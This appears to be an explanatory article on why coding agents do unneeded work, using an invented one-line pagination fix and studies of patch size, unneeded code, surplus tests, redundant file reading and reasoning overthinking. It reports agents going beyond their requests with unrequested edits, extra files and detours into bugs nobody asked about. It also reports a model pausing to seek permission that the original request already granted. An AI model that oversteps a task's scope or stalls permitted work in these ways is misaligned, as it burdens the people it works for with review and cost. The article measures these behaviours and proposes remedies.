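# Why language models do more work than simple tasks need, and how to limit it

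## What counts as doing too much

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a new one. Anthropic and OpenAI sell products in which their models, Claude and GPT respectively, do programming tasks by opening a project's files, changing and running the code, and reporting back. Sometimes the model does more than the task needs. When asked to correct one line, it may also produce new files, a batch of tests and a page of explanation, or it may correct only that line but read half the project first. Someone then has to review any extra material and pay for the extra work.

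Unneeded work is code, tests, reading, reasoning or text that the model could have left out without making the result worse for the person who asked. It can occur in any kind of task, but it is easiest to count in programming.

### From one request to many steps

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, short pieces that each have a number. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, an Anthropic explainer, Hallie (2026) gives the example of the programming keyword `const`, which might become the number 1978. The model produces one token per pass, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes. Providers bill by the token, so tokens are the usual measure of how much work a model has done.

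On its own a model only produces text. To change a file it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, offers it tools such as file editing, search and test running, and carries out the tool calls that the model writes. A model that works this way in a loop, until it ends its turn, is an agent. (Usage varies, and some engineers call the harness itself the agent.)

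Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends them to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to everything sent so far, and queries the model again. The turn ends when the model returns a message without another tool call. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and Bolin notes that its main product is often the code the agent changed rather than the closing message. A patch is the set of file changes that an agent or developer submits for a task.

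No step in this loop compares the work done so far with the size of the request. A harness can cap the number of tokens, but the cap only cuts off the output when the model reaches it. Otherwise the turn ends when the model writes a closing message, and when it does so depends mostly on what it learned in training about when a task is finished.

Users can shift that point with an effort setting, a request parameter that adjusts how thorough the model is. Anthropic's *Effort*, the reference page for the Claude models, lists five levels from low to max, and OpenAI has a similar parameter called "reasoning effort". The setting affects the model's actions as well as its silent reasoning. At a higher level, Hallie explains, Claude reads more files, runs more checks and gets further through a task before returning to the user. Anthropic describes effort as a behavioural signal, not a strict budget,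 so the same level can produce very different amounts of work on different tasks.

### A one-line fix, done twice

The following example is an invented illustration. An online shop shows its orders twenty to a page. The shop has 45 orders, but the list stops after two pages and the five remaining orders never appear. The owner asks an agent to fix the order list because it cuts off the last orders. The fault lies in one short function:

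```python
def page_count(total_orders, page_size):
    return total_orders // page_size
```

In Python the sign `//` divides and throws away the remainder, so 45 orders at 20 to a page give 2 where the shop needs 3. A minimal run goes like this. The agent searches for the code that counts pages, reads that file, and replaces the second line:

```python
    return (total_orders + page_size - 1) // page_size
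```

The patch replaces one line, adding one less than the page size before dividing so that the result rounds up. For 45 orders this gives 64 // 20, which is 3, and for 40 orders it gives 59 // 20, which is 2. The agent tries both numbers, runs the shop's existing tests (none of which covers page counting), and ends its turn with a sentence explaining the bug.

Now the same request, with the same arithmetic at the centre of the answer:

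```python
def ceil_divide(numerator, denominator):
    """Divide two integers and round the result up."""
    return (numerator + denominator - 1) // denominator

def page_count(total_orders, page_size):
    if not isinstance(total_orders, int) or total_orders < 0:
        raise ValueError("total_orders must be a non-negative integer")
    if not isinstance(page_size, int) or page_size < 1:
        raise ValueError("page_size must be a positive integer")
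    return ceil_divide(total_orders, page_size)
```

The agent writes eight new lines where one would have been enough. It also adds a file of twelve tests, `test_page_count.py`, and a document, `PAGINATION_FIX.md`, with headings for the cause, the solution and possible future improvements. When the owner opens the order list, it shows three pages, the same result as the short patch.

Over-engineering means adding abstractions, options, files or error handling that the task does not need. The helper function `ceil_divide` is an example, because it wraps a single line and only one place in the program uses it. The input validation is also over-engineering, because the shop's settings fix the page size at 20 and the number of orders comes from a database count, so neither of the errors it checks for can occur.

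Most of the test file is over-verification, which means testing or re-checking a result when further checks are unlikely to change it. The agent had already seen the function give the right answer for 45 and for 40. Ten of the twelve tests repeat that check with other numbers, and the last two only confirm that the needless validation raises its errors. The written document was also unnecessary, since one sentence in the closing message would have told the owner the same thing.

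The remaining kinds of excess work are over-editing and overthinking. Over-editing is changing more existing code than the task requires. The agent in the story would have over-edited if it had also renamed the variables in a neighbouring function that already worked. This makes a patch harder to review because the reviewer has to find the one line that matters among other changed lines. Overthinking is reasoning at length before or between actions without improving the result. An example would be spending several thousand tokens comparing ways to round a number up before editing the file. Neither overthinking nor opening files for no purpose shows in the patch, so a run can end in a perfect one-line fix and still contain a lot of unneeded work.

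### Needed by whom

Work is unneeded if removing it would leave the person who asked no worse off. The helper function is unneeded because moving its one line back into `page_count` would change nothing for anybody. The validation is a little harder to judge, because it is useless only as long as the page size stays fixed. If the owner plans to let customers choose how many orders they see, a check for zero becomes useful.

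Tests are even harder to classify because they help later, when somebody edits the function and breaks it. Deleting a test never changes what the program does today, so a definition based only on whether the shop still works would count every test as unneeded. "The result" therefore has to include what the person plans to do with the code, which people rarely say in a short request.

Suppose two people send the same request about the order list. One runs the shop alone at weekends and will delete any test file the agent adds. The other works in a team that accepts a bug fix only if it comes with a test that fails before the change and passes after it, so she would send back a minimal patch without one. The request is underspecified because it leaves open a choice that would change what the agent should deliver. Sometimes the project settles that choice, for example when every earlier fix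 in its history came with a test. If nothing in the project does, nothing the agent can read shows which person it is working for. Even then, one focused test would satisfy the team, so the ambiguity excuses only part of a long patch that adds twelve.

Real users disagree in the same way. A contributor to the blog of Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, described building a plugin with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. After fixing a database error, the model added configuration interfaces, error handling, input validation and progress indicators without being asked. Two of those additions are the kind that looked wasteful in the shop. The writer counted them as signs of "genuine development partnership", and noted that the plugin worked fully after only two follow-up prompts. Still, such additions make more sense in a new plugin that other people will use than in a function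 with one fault.

Anthropic's advice allows for users who want more than they literally ask for. *Prompting best practices*, its general guide to writing requests, rates a bare request for an analytics dashboard as less effective than one that also asks for as many relevant features as possible. That is good advice for someone who wants a full dashboard, but another user could type the same bare request and want a single chart.

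A fixed rule does not settle how much work a request needs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to be instructed to write no comments (notes in code for human readers) by default. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), this rule was wrong for some requests, because users have their own preferences and very complex code sometimes needs a long explanation. Staff who read records of the company's internal use also found single requests in which the model received contradictory instructions, one to leave documentation as appropriate and another to write no comments at all.

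### Which models do it, by their makers' account

Although some cases are doubtful, doing too much is not purely a matter of taste. Both companies publish guides that tell paying customers how particular models behave, and several of these guides explicitly describe unneeded work. A company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product, so these passages are good evidence that the behaviour occurs, though poor evidence of how often. The companies write that a model "can" or "might" do something without giving rates, and a model may have habits that its guide leaves out. Researchers have measured the amount by counting the surplus code in finished patches.

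Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, is the closest to the shop example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) dates Opus 4.5 to November 2025, and as of December 2026 the company still tells customers that both models tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested.

Later Claude models have related habits, though the details vary by release. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* reports that the model, released in June 2026, can gather more context and deliberate more than routine work needs when run at higher effort. The guide includes an instruction to prevent unrequested code cleanup at those levels. Without guidance, the model may also write comments that only restate the next line of code, or attach a heavily structured description to a patch. The guide also credits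 higher effort with excellent checking and the most rigorous output, so the setting that leads to unneeded work also improves results.

Claude Opus 5 followed in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, it can add steps that the user did not request, and the documents it writes to disk are often longer than those of earlier models. It also checks its own work without being asked, so it checks too much when a customer's instructions also tell it to verify.

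Claude Fable 5.1, a successor to Fable 5 from later in 2026, does too much mainly when the user asks for an open-ended feature. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* mentions that the model sometimes also repairs nearby code, extends behaviour the task didn't mention, and commits more test files than the change warrants. A bug report about a single function leaves far less room for such additions, so the passage does not show that Fable 5.1 would produce the long patch in the shop.

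The word "committed" matters in that list because committing a file makes it a permanent part of the project's history. A throwaway script that tries `page_count` on 45 orders uses some tokens once, but the shop's owner has to keep a committed test file working for years. Anthropic reports that its recent models sometimes create temporary files as a scratchpad, and that this can improve the result. So a script may be useful while the agent works and unneeded once it finishes, in which case the only fault is leaving it behind.

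Anthropic also reports that the same model, Fable 5.1, sometimes does too little. On long, complex jobs that nobody is watching, it sometimes stops after describing its next step, or stops to request permission for something the original request already covered. Doing too much and doing too little are evidently separate failings rather than two ends of one scale, since one model can add test files to a feature and also leave a longer job unfinished.

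OpenAI describes a narrower habit in GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that the model tends to test thoroughly before it treats a coding task as complete, and that on smaller tasks this can mean broader tests than the task requires. In the shop example, this would mean adding the test file but not the helper function or the validation. The same page also says that Astra respects the boundaries of a task, and that in several evaluations it achieved stronger results than earlier models with substantially fewer output tokens. Both descriptions can be true, because a model can be economical over a range of demanding tasks and still run a dozen tests on a one-line change.

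## Unneeded code and extra tests in finished patches

The simplest way to look for unneeded code is to compare an agent's patch with the one a human developer wrote for the same issue. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, allows this comparison on 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the developers' patch and with tests, hidden from the agent, that decide whether a new patch works.

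*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the length in characters of agents' and developers' patches on this benchmark. The comparison included only patches that solved the task and left out test changes, newly added files and everything not written in Python. The agents' patches were still longer on average. For every model, more than 15% of the working patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developer's.

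Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, counted changed lines instead. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers. Outside test files the ratio fell to 1.09, and on program code alone it was 0.86, so the typical model wrote slightly less code than the developers did. The two studies used different models and harnesses, but their results may not disagree much. A minority of patches in which an agent changed, say, five lines where the developer changed one could raise an average of ratios even if most patches are of ordinary length.

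The size of a patch also doesn't show whether all its code was needed. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol write almost the same amount of code (0.86 and 0.84 lines per developer line), but when Goel and colleagues broke the patches into parts, they found more unneeded code in GPT-6.1 Sol's.

### Removing one piece at a time

Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, begins by replaying the agent's run. The run's log records every tool call but not the state of the files between calls, so the program starts from the original files, applies the agent's edits in order, and notes which step last wrote each line. The researchers discard any run whose replay doesn't reproduce the submitted patch. On SWE-bench Verified, 96.7% of the runs replayed exactly.

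Next the program splits the patch into units that it can undo separately. Each unit is either a continuous block of changed lines in one file or an entire new file. The program merges blocks that have at most one unchanged line between them. It sorts the units into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and edits that touch only comments or formatting.

Each unit then gets an origin, the latest step that wrote or deleted any of its lines. Two fixed rules and a language model (GPT-6.1 Sol) label that step by its purpose, such as reproducing the bug, testing a hypothesis, writing the fix or revising it.

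Finally, the program restores the original lines of one unit, leaves the rest of the patch alone, and reruns the task's tests. If a test now fails, the patch needed that unit. If everything still passes, the unit counts as unneeded. The program puts the unit back and moves on to the next. Necessity precision, or NP, is the share of units that pass this examination:

```
NP = needed units / all units
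```

Suppose the shop's owner asks for a menu that lets customers choose how many orders they see on a page (another invented example). The agent's patch has five code units. One adds the menu, one reads the customer's choice, one passes it to the database query, and one passes it to `page_count`. The fifth rewrites a function that formats dates. Undoing any of the first four makes a test fail, while undoing the date change does not:

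```
NP = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8
```

A patch can score 1 and still be larger than it needs to be, because the score only means that no single unit can be removed. The long patch from the shop is an example. Its helper function, validation and corrected return line have only one unchanged line among them, so the program would merge them into one code unit. Undoing that unit brings back the original bug, so the over-engineered patch would get a perfect score for its code, the same as the one-line fix.

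Moving the helper to a separate file would not change this. The program would then treat them as two units, but `page_count` would crash without the helper, so both would count as needed. The program can also make the opposite mistake when a patch contains two checks that do the same job. It can safely remove either one alone, so it marks both as unneeded even though the patch needs one of them.

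### What the patches contained

Goel and colleagues applied the method to 7,660 runs in which the agent had solved its task. The runs came from 18 models, all using GitHub's Copilot CLI as the harness. Of the runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They graded the developers' patches in the same way.

On SWE-bench Verified, tests made up 61% of the edits beyond the necessary code, unneeded code 21%, documentation 13%, and comments and formatting 5%. All tests count as extra here, even useful ones, because the benchmark resets test files before it grades a patch, so removing a test can never make the task fail. The researchers therefore left tests out of their main score.

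On code alone, the average NP was 0.887, meaning that about 11% of the code units in an average patch were unneeded. This average understates the excess because more than half the patches contain only one code unit, and a working patch with one code unit automatically scores 1. Across all code units, about 26% were unneeded. The developers' figures also rise, from 14% in the average patch to 33% of all units.

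To test whether unneeded code affects a program's behavior, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that called the changed code and printed the results, and the researchers ran them with and without each unneeded unit. The program behaved differently in 89% of cases. For example, the validation in the shop raises an error when given a negative number of orders, where the short fix would return a page count. Reviewers can't treat such code as harmless, because it changes what the program does on some input that nobody asked about.

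Before the main experiments, the researchers registered the hypothesis that at least 40% of the unneeded material would come from steps in which the agent was exploring or testing an idea. For code, the share was 4% (154 of 3,987 units), evidently because agents delete their scratch scripts and debugging prints before they finish. A harness that cleaned up after debugging would therefore remove very little. Steps that first wrote the fix produced 83% of the unneeded code, and steps that revised it produced another 11%. Of the code units written in first attempts, 25% were unneeded, compared with 29% of those written in revisions.

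The amount of unneeded code differed a good deal between models. Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23 unneeded code units per task and Claude Sonnet 5 left 0.34, although the two solved almost the same share of tasks.

On DeepSWE, by contrast, code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. The average NP for code fell to 0.797, so about a fifth of the code units in a patch were unneeded. The tasks explain much of the difference. SWE-bench Verified tasks are mostly repairs, whereas DeepSWE tasks are new features, and DeepSWE patches have about six times as many units. A feature leaves more room for design choices, and its tests are unlikely to check all of them. Patches with one code unit, which automatically get a perfect score, are presumably rare as well. The developers' own patches scored 0.785 on DeepSWE, so the agents alone don't explain the lower figure.

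### Agents against developers

On SWE-bench Verified, the agents seem to leave less unneeded code than the human developers, with an average NP of 0.887 against 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less than the developers, and only three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left significantly more. But the result depends on each task's tests, which do not cover everything a good fix should do. If a developer handles both an empty list and a missing one, and the tests cover only the empty list, the code for the missing list looks unneeded.

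Goel and colleagues therefore added a stricter check. They ran the same short scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developer's version. If the developer's version behaved like the full patch, they counted the unit as needed, because the developer had also wanted what it did. By this test, 35% of the agents' flagged units that they could examine were needed. For another 45%, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the unit, so the agent had made a change that the developer had not. Most of the other units made no difference in any script.

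The stricter check rescued far more of the developers' code: 84% of their flagged units. That reversed the comparison, as the table shows.

| What makes a code unit needed | Agents' average NP | Developers' average NP |
|---|---|---|
| A task test fails without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| A test fails, or the unit matches the developer's behaviour | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| A test fails, or the unit changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

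The second row favours the developers because it uses the behaviour of their own patch as the standard. Any unit in a developer's patch that has a visible effect therefore counts as needed, while an agent's code that handles an unusual input sensibly but differently does not. The third row removes that advantage by accepting every change in behaviour, including unwanted ones, and the agents move slightly ahead again. The three checks don't establish whether agents or humans leave more unneeded code. The estimate for the agents alone is more consistent. On the first two checks, between 7% and 11% of the code units in an average agent patch were unneeded.

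The researchers prepared a labelling exercise to test whether human reviewers would want the flagged code removed, but they have not yet collected the labels. As a substitute, they checked where the flagged units were and found that 43% were outside every function the developer had changed. The flag predicted whether a unit was outside those functions much better than the unit's size did.

### Overengineered, or only wordy

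Removal tests show that a unit is unneeded, but not what is wrong with it. Wang and colleagues took the working patches that were longer than the developer's and asked two language models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, why each was longer. The models could choose one or more reasons from a list of five.

Both models identified wordy code as a leading cause, in around 60% of the longer patches. Wordy code does the same thing as the developer's code in more lines, for example by using variables that serve no purpose. They identified scope creep, meaning changes beyond the request, in 50–65%. Overly defensive code, such as error handling that the developer had left out, appeared in 20–30%, and excessive comments and documentation in a similar share. The "overengineered" category was the least common, at about 10%.

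That figure is low partly because the category is narrow. It covers unneeded new classes and functions, unnecessary options for flexibility, and general solutions to specific problems. In the shop example, `ceil_divide` would belong here, but the validation would count as overly defensive code instead. The test file and the document would not count because the researchers removed new files before they began. Over-engineering is therefore more common than one patch in ten if it also includes needless error handling and extra files.

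The judges were also instructed to treat the developer's patch as the best possible one, so a reasonable choice that differed from it could count against the agent. Removal tests avoid this problem, but they miss wordiness almost entirely. If an agent writes six lines where two would do, deleting all six breaks the program, so the unit counts as needed. This is probably one reason the judges found so much more to object to than Goel and colleagues did.

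### Whether the added tests find bugs

Tests are the largest part of what agents add, and they may be worth having. More than four-fifths of the SWE-bench Verified patches in Goel and colleagues' study changed a test file. To judge these tests, the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code of 271 tasks, for example by changing a constant or deleting a statement. A useful test should fail when such a bug is present.

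The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the tests already in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests for the task. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed, about 5% of the total.

The added tests are weaker evidence that the fix was right. The agent saw a test fail before the fix and pass after it, as the team in the earlier example requires, in only 8.7% of the patches that added or changed tests. GPT-6 Astra was an exception, at 38%. In about half of the patches, the agent wrote all the surviving tests after finishing the necessary code. Such tests may still fail on the old version, but the agent has not checked. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra tends to test more broadly than small tasks require, so wasteful testing on one-line fixes seems to accompany better testing practice.

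Some of the tests also cover unneeded code. Among patches that contained both tests and unneeded code, 38% of the test units referred to names that occurred only in the unneeded code.

The number of tests is easier to judge when writing tests is the whole task. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) deleted the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and told three agents to replace them. On average, all three agents' tests caught more planted bugs than the human tests, though Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, only matched the human tests on large projects. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as the humans. Its tests covered 2.2 lines of the program each, compared with 8.5 for human tests and 11.6 for Codex's.

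Some of the tests checked nothing. Pasternak and colleagues identified these by replacing the functions in each project with stubs that do nothing and counting the tests that still passed. Claude Code had the highest share of them on average. It also used 6.4 times as many output tokens as Codex for every bug caught.

On a large enough task, however, the same model writes too few tests. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) gave agents only the written specification of a complete application and asked them to write tests for it. Claude Opus 5 caught the most planted bugs, at 55.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 50.1%. Nearly all of their tests were correct, but the tests missed many input combinations that would have exposed a bug. Every model wrote fewer tests than the reference suite contained, and larger suites tended to catch more bugs.

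*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern, with better models writing fewer and more precise tests on its test-writing tasks. The results probably differ because those tasks call for particular missing tests and penalise irrelevant ones, while a full specification contains hundreds of separate requirements. The right number of tests depends on how much behaviour there is to check, so a one-line fix needs very few.

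### Whether writing tests helps solve the task

A test can also help during the run by showing the agent that its patch is wrong. If tests help in this way, agents that write them should have a higher resolve rate (the share of attempted tasks whose final patch passes the task's tests).

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared models from late 2025 on SWE-bench Verified and found little sign that writing new tests helped them solve tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Differences between models could have many other causes, so the researchers also varied the instructions while keeping the model the same.

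Researchers told GPT-5.2 to write at least one new test file for each of 500 tasks. It did so almost every time and used 20% more output tokens, but it solved 359 tasks, the same number as before, although 27 of them were tasks it had previously failed. Gemini 3 Pro solved five fewer tasks when given a similar instruction. The researchers told two other models not to create test files. Kimi K2 Thinking then solved 13 fewer tasks and used about half as many input tokens, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved nine fewer and used a third fewer input tokens.

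None of these changes in the number of solved tasks was statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the tests were useless. For Kimi, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and both models that had to give up test files solved slightly fewer tasks. Each model also ran only once under each instruction.

Even without new test files, the agents could check their work by running the project's existing tests or trying the code directly. Many of the files that Chen and colleagues counted were closer to trying the code than to proper tests. Files by Claude Opus 4.5 had about four statements that print a value for the agent to look at for every statement that checks a value.

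Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 tasks. Within a given task, the agents that spent more of their steps on validation succeeded more often. They counted every test run and reproduction script as validation, whoever had written the tests. The comparison cannot show that validation caused the success, because better models may both validate more and write better patches.

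*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a test's quality. One agent wrote a test from the bug report, and another repaired the code but could not alter the test. The repairing agent, built on a fairly small Qwen model, solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified without any tests, 57.3% with tests written by the same Qwen model, and 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Poor tests lowered the score because the agent revised its patch until it passed tests that checked for the wrong behavior.

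Tao and colleagues also explain why an agent's tests may miss its own mistakes. Suppose a function breaks only when it receives an empty list, and the agent overlooks this. It fixes the ordinary case and writes a test for that case. The test passes because it is based on the same misunderstanding as the patch. Ten more tests from the same run may well be based on it too. This is the best argument against the many tests in the shop example, and it is also a reason to get one test from somewhere else, perhaps from a separate agent that has never seen the patch.

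Committed tests are also meant to catch later mistakes, which a resolve rate cannot measure. The planted-bug results suggest that agents' tests would often catch them. But someone has to read the tests first, and Wang and colleagues point out that when an AI writes both the code and the tests, the user must also check that the tests express what was wanted.

Records from real projects do not show that reviewers prefer patches with tests. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) examined about 33,000 changes that agents proposed to popular open-source projects in 2025. Projects accepted 72% of Claude Code's proposals with tests and 71% of those without, and the two rates were also close for most other agents. Devin was the exception, with 44% accepted with tests and 61% without. Proposals with tests were much larger, and for every agent except Codex they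 took longer to close. Larger changes probably attract both more tests and more discussion, so the tests did not necessarily cause the delay.

On this evidence, a focused test that checks the requested behaviour is usually worth the few lines it adds, at least in a project that somebody will maintain. More tests of the same behaviour are much less useful, since they use tokens and a reviewer's time and are likely to miss the same problems as the first.

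### Removing the unneeded code afterwards

If unneeded code can be separated from the rest of a patch, software might be able to remove it before anyone has to read it. Outside a benchmark, there are no hidden task tests for checking what is safe to remove, so Goel and colleagues tried three methods that don't use them.

The first was to stop the agent as soon as its own tests passed. The researchers took about 3,000 runs in which the agent had kept editing after that point, and graded each patch as it stood when the tests first passed. The patch still solved the task in 97% of cases, but it already contained the unneeded code, with 7,269 units of code against 7,419 in the final version. The later editing had mostly gone into tests, documents, or changes that cancelled each other out.

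For the self-audit, a model received its own finished patch and the original issue, and had to justify each block of changes or drop it. If the original model was no longer available, a closely related one did the audit. The models dropped 1,238 blocks of code. By the stricter of the two main checks, 66% of these were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of all the unneeded code. They dropped 40.5% of their own unrequested changes, but only 2.6% of the units that the task tests required. The removals broke 1.8% of the patches.

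In test-based pruning, a program applies the removal method. It undoes one unit, runs the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, and leaves the unit out if they all pass. It then tries the next unit on what remains. This found 67% of the unneeded code, nearly twice as much as the self-audit, but only 46% of what it removed was unneeded. After pruning, about 11% of the patches no longer solved the task.

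Most of the wrong deletions removed code for a case that neither the project's tests nor the agent's tests covered, so no test failed. In the shop example, no existing test covers page counting. If the agent had also fixed a second fault there without writing a test for it, pruning would have restored that fault unnoticed. The agent's tests therefore also protect necessary code from removal. When pruning used the projects' existing tests alone, only 22% of the deletions were correct.

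Tests also protect code that should be removed. In a simulation over nearly all the SWE-bench Verified patches, the agents' tests blocked the removal of 617 of 2,717 unneeded units of code. In the shop example, the two tests of the unneeded validation would block its removal.

Pruning worked on only 2,495 of the 6,724 patches the researchers tried, mostly because the others had no separate test command that the program could reuse. For patches that had been through both the self-audit and pruning, the researchers also tried removing only what both had marked as unneeded. About 98% of those patches still passed the stricter check, but nearly three-quarters of the unneeded code remained.

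## Exploration and reasoning the task did not need

Pruning a patch does not recover the time and money the user has already spent on the reading and reasoning that came before it.

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of agents' output is wasted. They recorded runs by six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi-K3, on customer-service, programming and general tool-use tasks. A language model read each finished run and marked the text that the agent could have left out without losing useful work. The marked text made up about 18% of the output tokens. On more than 45% of the tasks, one agent wasted more tokens than another agent produced in total while solving the same task.

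For almost every model, the largest category of marked text was detours, explorations that looked reasonable when the agent began them but turned out not to matter. Other marked text was repetition or filler, such as restating a plan, fetching the same record twice, or announcing an action just before taking it. The amount of waste depended more on the kind of task than on the model. It was generally highest on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent must first work out which of many unfamiliar tools to use.

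The 18% counts only text that the models wrote. Opening a file takes one short command, which adds little to that text, but the harness resends the file's contents at every later step. Needless reading therefore uses more tokens than its share of the output suggests.

### Reading more than the task needs

An agent usually starts without knowing where the fault is, so it has to search. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that reading files and folders used 76.1% of all tokens when Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on SWE-bench Verified. Yet these tasks can often be solved by opening only a few files. According to *RepoMirage* (2026), GPT-5 opened a single file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved and at most three in 88%. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened about four on average, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.

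Researchers can estimate how much work searching takes by telling the agent where to look. In *TraceLite* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna used about 30% fewer tokens when it was given the location of the relevant code at the start. *Can Coding Agents Solve Repository-Level Issues with Rendered Code?* (2026) reports that, with the location supplied, reading fell from 40.1% to 19.2% of the agent's actions and searching from 31.0% to 16.7%, while running tests rose to more than half. These savings are an upper limit on the waste, because some searching is necessary to find the right file without the hint.

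Repeated reading is easier to call unnecessary. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) points out that an agent gets no signal that it has already read the file it is about to open. The model has to find the earlier copy in a long conversation. In the runs *TraceLite* analysed, 41.75% of tool results overlapped with at least one other result in the same run.

The harness causes some of this repetition. When a conversation grows too long, many harnesses compact it by replacing the older part with a summary. The agent then no longer has the exact text of the files it read and may open them again. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) counted 61 repeated reads in nine runs, of which 24 fetched text that the agent had already read before a compaction. Three of the runs contained 55 of the repeats and four contained none, so the problem is occasional. A second read after compaction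 may also be necessary if the summary dropped a detail the agent needs.

Standing instructions can also make agents read more. Many projects contain a file, often named `AGENTS.md`, that tells agents how to work there. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents with such a file searched more, read more files and ran more tests, but the overviews in these files did not help them reach the relevant code sooner. The extra work came mostly from agents following the file's instructions.

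### Side issues met on the way

While reading, an agent also comes across problems that nobody asked it to solve. Programmers often mark unfinished work with a `TODO` comment, which may stay in the code for years after the work is done. A person working on something else skips it, but an agent receives it in the same conversation as the user's request, where a note that something needs fixing looks much like an instruction.

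In *Agent Distraction*, Saccone and Garikapati (2026) measured how often this happens at Google, using records of hundreds of millions of agent steps from thousands of engineers' work. They chose TODO comments with bug numbers because software can check automatically whether the agent went on to do something about the bug, whether the engineer's prompt had mentioned it, and whether it was still open.

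In 13% of the sessions where an agent read files, it encountered at least one such comment. The agents ignored the comment in 94% of encounters and acted on it in 6%. In 83% of the cases where they acted, the engineer had not asked about the bug.

Saccone and Garikapati found that the bug was already closed in 41% of these unprompted detours, either because someone had fixed it (32%) or because the team had decided not to (9%). One agent was investigating an unrelated problem when it read a comment about a bug fixed in 2023 and spent several steps looking into it. The bug was still open in 57% of the detours. In 61% of those, the agent only looked up the bug, which leaves nothing in the patch, and in the other 39% it edited code. The remaining 2% of detours involved duplicate or restricted bug reports.

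Sessions with an unprompted detour took 70% more steps, used 77% more tokens and kept the engineer waiting 105% longer. The regression behind these figures controlled for the developer, code complexity, task type, model class, number of files read, length of the first prompt and when the comment appeared. But the detours weren't assigned at random, and an agent struggling with a hard task may both run longer and take more detours, so the detours probably didn't cause all of the extra work.

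The detours are also rare. If each exposed session had contained exactly one such comment, about 0.65% of file-reading sessions would have included an unprompted detour (13% × 6% × 83%). If those sessions were otherwise average in size and each used 77% more tokens as a result, total token use would rise by about half a percent. The true figure is higher if sessions often contain several comments. Numbered TODOs are also only one kind of distraction, and Saccone and Garikapati used them as a measurable stand-in for others, including outdated specifications and documents.

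Google responded by cleaning up the code. Its agents searched for TODO comments about closed bugs, checked the history of the bug and the file, and proposed a deletion only when the comment no longer served a purpose. They removed thousands of comments in six months, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the proposals.

### Reasoning at length over an easy question

Reasoning models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer. They do not automatically stop when they reach the right answer, because they have no answer key and can always check once more.

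The early research on overthinking used simple arithmetic. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked QwQ-32B-Preview, one of the first open reasoning models, for the sum of 2 and 3. It wrote 13 solutions, although the first one was correct. To measure the excess, the researchers divided the tokens up to the first correct answer by all the tokens in the response:

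```
efficiency = 39 / 901 = 4.3%
```

They also tested QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 on school and competition mathematics. When a response contained the correct answer, the first solution already had it in more than 92% of cases. Both models wrote more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones, though hard problems should get more if the later solutions are meant to catch mistakes.

Vague requests pose a different problem, because reasoning cannot supply what the user left out. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the closest controlled test of this in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. They removed one number from each of 582 grade-school word problems and checked by hand that each had become unsolvable. The table compares responses to the complete and incomplete versions. A model "declined" if it pointed out the missing information and either gave no answer or asked for the number.

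| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Declined when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

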